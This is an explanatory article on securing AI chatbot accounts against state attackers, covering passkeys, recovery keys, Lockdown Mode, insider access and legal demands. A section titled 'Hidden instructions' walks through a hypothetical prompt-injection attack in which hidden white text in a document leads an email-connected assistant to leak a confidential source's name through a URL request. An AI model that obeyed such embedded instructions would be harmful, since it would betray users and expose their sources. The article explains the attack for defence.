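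OpenAI's Advanced Account Security has stricter recovery rules than Google's Advanced Protection Program. On an ordinary account, OpenAI's support staff can grant a one-time login by email after checking the requester's identity, so an impostor can try to deceive them. Advanced Account Security removes recovery by email and text, and support staff can't add a new sign-in method or reset the account. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) endorses this because attackers often target support workers.

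OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes the recovery keys that replace these recovery routes. Users save the keys during setup. Each key works once, and the account unlocks 48 hours after someone enters a valid one. Because people type recovery keys by hand, a fake page could still ask for one, but the delay gives the owner some time to notice the theft. An owner who loses every passkey, security key and recovery key may lose the account permanently. That risk is easier to accept for a chatbot than for email, since most people could start again with a new chatbot account if they keep copies of important work elsewhere.

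Sessions are also shorter, so a stolen cookie stops working sooner, although OpenAI doesn't say how long a session lasts. The owner receives an email about each new login and can sign out any device. But someone who controls the inbox can delete these alerts, and an attacker who reuses a stolen session may not trigger one, because that doesn't require a new login.

OpenAI also stops using the account's conversations to train its models, which removes one of the reasons its staff and contractors may read them. The conversations stay in the account, so an intruder who gets in can still read them.

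Accounts that an employer manages through ChatGPT Enterprise can't use the setting, so a journalist with such an account depends on the newspaper's own sign-in system. People with personal accounts can switch the setting off, which brings back passwords and email recovery. Police who force someone to unlock a phone could presumably switch it off too.

### Why some users have no choice

Trusted Access for Cyber is an OpenAI programme that gives vetted security specialists models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. From 1 June 2026, individual members who used the most capable and permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in systems resist phishing. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standards, says the rule becomes stricter from 1 September, when individual members must use a passkey stored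 on a physical key, which nobody can copy remotely, or return to the default models.

OpenAI treats these members differently because a thief who takes over such an account gets access to the model as well as the member's data. The thief could then use the model against strangers, who had no control over how well the member protected the account. Physical keys also make stolen accounts harder to resell.

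A journalist's weak password can also harm other people, including sources who never chose to be in the account. But the argument for requiring strong sign-in is weaker for journalists than for the security specialists. OpenAI has already checked the specialists' identities and can offer them an ordinary model if they refuse. It doesn't know which of its other users are journalists, and a dissident might reasonably refuse to identify themselves. OpenAI could encourage strong sign-in without asking users who they are, for example by suggesting it to anyone who connects an email account.

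### How other AI companies compare

The main AI companies differ most in whether they run their own sign-in system or rely on another account.

| Account | Sign-in | If the user loses their sign-in method |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary | Password, plus a second step if the user adds one | Email recovery, with some help from support staff |
| ChatGPT with Advanced Account Security | Passkey or security key only | A backup passkey or key, or a recovery key and a 48-hour wait |
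| Claude, August 2026 | Google account or emailed link | Recovery of the Google or email account |
| Google account in the Advanced Protection Program | Passkey or security key on a new device | A backup key, or identity checks that take a few days |

Claude accounts don't have their own passwords. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* tells users to continue with Google or ask for a login link by email. Assodigitale's *Claude senza autenticazione a due fattori* (2026), an Italian summary of a TechCrunch guide, notes that Claude therefore has no multifactor authentication. Anyone who controls a user's inbox can get into the account.

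The emailed login link also has the weakness that attackers exploit on Signal. A user who opens it on a different device from the one that requested it gets a code to type into the first device. An attacker could request a login for someone else's address and then talk that person into handing over the code. Enrolling the Google account used for Claude in the Advanced Protection Program blocks attacks through the inbox, but it doesn't stop users from giving away a code, so they should never share one.

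Google's Gemini uses a Google account, so people enrolled in the Advanced Protection Program already have phishing-resistant sign-in for their Gemini conversations. Microsoft's Copilot works with Microsoft accounts, and Microsoft began making passkeys the default for organisations in September 2026. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* (2026) notes that Google and Microsoft had already adopted the standards that OpenAI's setting uses. Using one strong login for everything is convenient, but an intruder who gets past it can reach both the user's email and their AI conversations. Meta's Strict Account Settings protect WhatsApp accounts, mainly from strangers' messages and calls, and weren't designed for stored AI conversations.

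ChatGPT and Claude let users see and end their active sessions. Perplexity, an AI search service, offers multifactor authentication and lets users sign out everywhere, but it doesn't list their devices. Where a list is available, people who have connected sensitive accounts should check it regularly, because an unfamiliar device may be the only visible sign of an intruder.

### Do AI companies warn users about state attacks?

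Google sends threat notifications to its account holders, such as its December 2025 warnings about Predator. Those warnings were about spyware, but the people who received them may well use the same Google accounts for Gemini.

Anthropic's emails of August 2026 resembled threat notifications. They told users that malware had probably stolen their Claude sessions. Anthropic signed those users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. Unlike Apple's warnings, the emails named the malware. But they described a general criminal-style campaign and did not suggest that a state had chosen the victims. One recipient traced the infection to a pirated game, according to Zorz.

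Anthropic told recipients to remove the malware first and then change the password of the email account they use for Claude. The order matters because malware that is still running can copy the new password. Zorz adds that criminals may imitate the emails, so recipients should open Claude themselves instead of following a link.

OpenAI's login alerts notify a user that someone has signed in, but they don't show whether it was a state-sponsored attacker, an ordinary criminal, or the user on a new laptop. OpenAI and Anthropic both investigate state-sponsored actors and publish their findings, so they may have enough evidence to send more specific warnings in some cases. They could also warn people who have no account with them. Anthropic, for example, found that an actor linked to Iran had used Claude to profile hundreds of people, all of them possible targets. Warnings to these people would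 have to be worded carefully, because profiling doesn't prove that an attack will follow, but they would arrive before the first spear-phishing message.

### Hidden instructions

An attacker who can control an account's AI assistant doesn't need to break into the account. One way to do this is prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. The language model receives both the user's request and this material as text, and it can't always distinguish which instructions to follow.

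Suppose Reyes has an assistant that can read her email, and she asks it to summarise a report from a stranger. The report contains an instruction in white letters on a white background, which the assistant can read but she can't see. The instruction is to find the name of her insurance source and open a web page whose address includes that name. If the assistant does this, its request for the page sends the name to the attacker's server, and Reyes may see only a good summary.

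Her passkey doesn't stop this attack, because she is signed in and the assistant is using access she gave it. The attack requires hidden text, access to private data and a way to send the data out. Reyes could prevent this attack by disconnecting her email before opening a stranger's file, but the assistant could then no longer use her email to help her.

AI companies train their models to resist such instructions, but they have not solved the problem. Nolan (2025) reported OpenAI's view that some of these attacks on AI browsers are probably here to stay. OpenAI once wrote on its help page that prompt injection was "not currently a major risk" (The Decoder), but by December 2026 it called prompt injection a known risk whenever an AI system handles untrusted content. OpenAI publishes no count of successful attacks on that page, so users can't tell how often these attacks succeed against people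 like them.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers people with sensitive data a setting called Lockdown Mode, which makes it harder for information to get out of ChatGPT. Apple has an unrelated setting of the same name that makes it harder for an exploit to get into a phone. People worried about both risks can turn on both settings.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February for organisations, including companies, schools and healthcare providers. The setting was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

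The setting blocks many of the ways an assistant could send data to an attacker. ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, so Reyes's assistant could not contact the attacker's server. ChatGPT also can't fetch images from the web, download files, carry out deep research or act as an agent on websites. On personal accounts, the setting blocks live access to connected services, and changes to them, when either would conflict with its protections. OpenAI enforces these limits with fixed rules outside the model, which makes them more dependable than training alone because they hold even if the model follows instructions in hidden text.

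In this mode, search results may be old or missing, and many of the features that make an assistant useful stop working. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient, but someone who does so to open a stranger's link loses the protection when they most need it.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't change memory, file uploads, or whether conversations can be shared or used for training. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, for example by making the assistant leave a damaging passage out of its summary. In organisations that manage their own workspaces, the setting doesn't switch off every connected app, and administrators have to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises them against allowing apps they don't trust, and against letting trusted apps make changes that an outsider could see.

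Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's internet access either. A programmer could turn on both of OpenAI's security settings and have strong sign-in for Codex but no protection there against hidden instructions to send code to an attacker. The help page doesn't mention dots, so the mode may not cover them. Xcelcor recommends a separate setting for dots that makes the assistant ask before opening each new website.

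### When the intruder works for the company

None of these settings would have protected a Saudi critic from Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia. An insider like him can open user records with the company's own tools, so he doesn't need the user's password or security key.

The safety of users depends on the safety of staff, because a state that can't get past a dissident's passkey may find it easier to bribe, threaten or deceive an employee who can look up the dissident's account. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says in Biometric Update's *OpenAI rolls out passkeys for ChatGPT, partners with Yubico* that physical security keys are a standard part of how the company protects employees. The keys protect employees' logins from thieves, but they don't protect users from an employee who has agreed to help a state.

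An ordinary AI service has to process the text of a question to answer it, so it can't protect conversations the way Signal does, by passing on messages that its servers can't decrypt. It usually also stores the conversation so that the user can return to it. The company must therefore control which employees can open stored conversations.

OpenAI says that a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors may see users' content, but only to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user who has asked for support, handle legal matters, or improve models if the user hasn't opted out. It says it limits access to people who need it, logs and monitors every access, and trains staff in security and privacy beforehand.

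These rules are sensible, and a log would help catch someone who looked up hundreds of critics. But a recruited employee in the abuse team could open one dissident's account and record a plausible reason. To detect that, the company would have to tie each look-up to a real case and have someone else check a sample of the look-ups. It could also require a second person's approval before anyone reads a full conversation, and create accounts for invented dissidents, which no honest employee would have a reason to open.

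OpenAI's page doesn't include figures on how many people have access, how often they use it or how many have broken the rules. Publishing these figures would reveal little to a spy and would let outsiders judge whether "limited" means 20 people or 2,000. OpenAI could also usefully disclose what contractors can see, since a state can recruit them as easily as employees.

Users can reduce what an insider could find. Turning off training removes one reason for staff to read users' conversations, and deleting a chat removes it from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless the company has to keep it for legal or security reasons or has already separated it from the account. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days. Users who discuss a confidential source are safest if they never type the source's name and instead use a label only they understand.

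### Lawful demands

A government can also order a company to hand over a user's data, and passkeys and Lockdown Mode don't prevent this. Unlike hacking or bribery, such an order can be legal, and the employee who copies the conversations does so as part of their job. OpenAI (2026) lists complying with legal obligations among its purposes for using personal data.

Protection against government demands for account data comes from law and company policy. A company can check that a demand is genuine and within the government's powers, challenge one that is too broad, and tell the user unless the law forbids it. It can also publish how many demands it receives from each country and how often it complies. A company may be able to refuse the state that an exile fled, especially if it has no staff or business there, but it has much less freedom to refuse a valid order in its home country.

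Refusing a state's legal demand may give that state more reason to recruit an insider. A company that refuses foreign governments' demands should therefore be particularly strict about who can access the accounts of those governments' critics.
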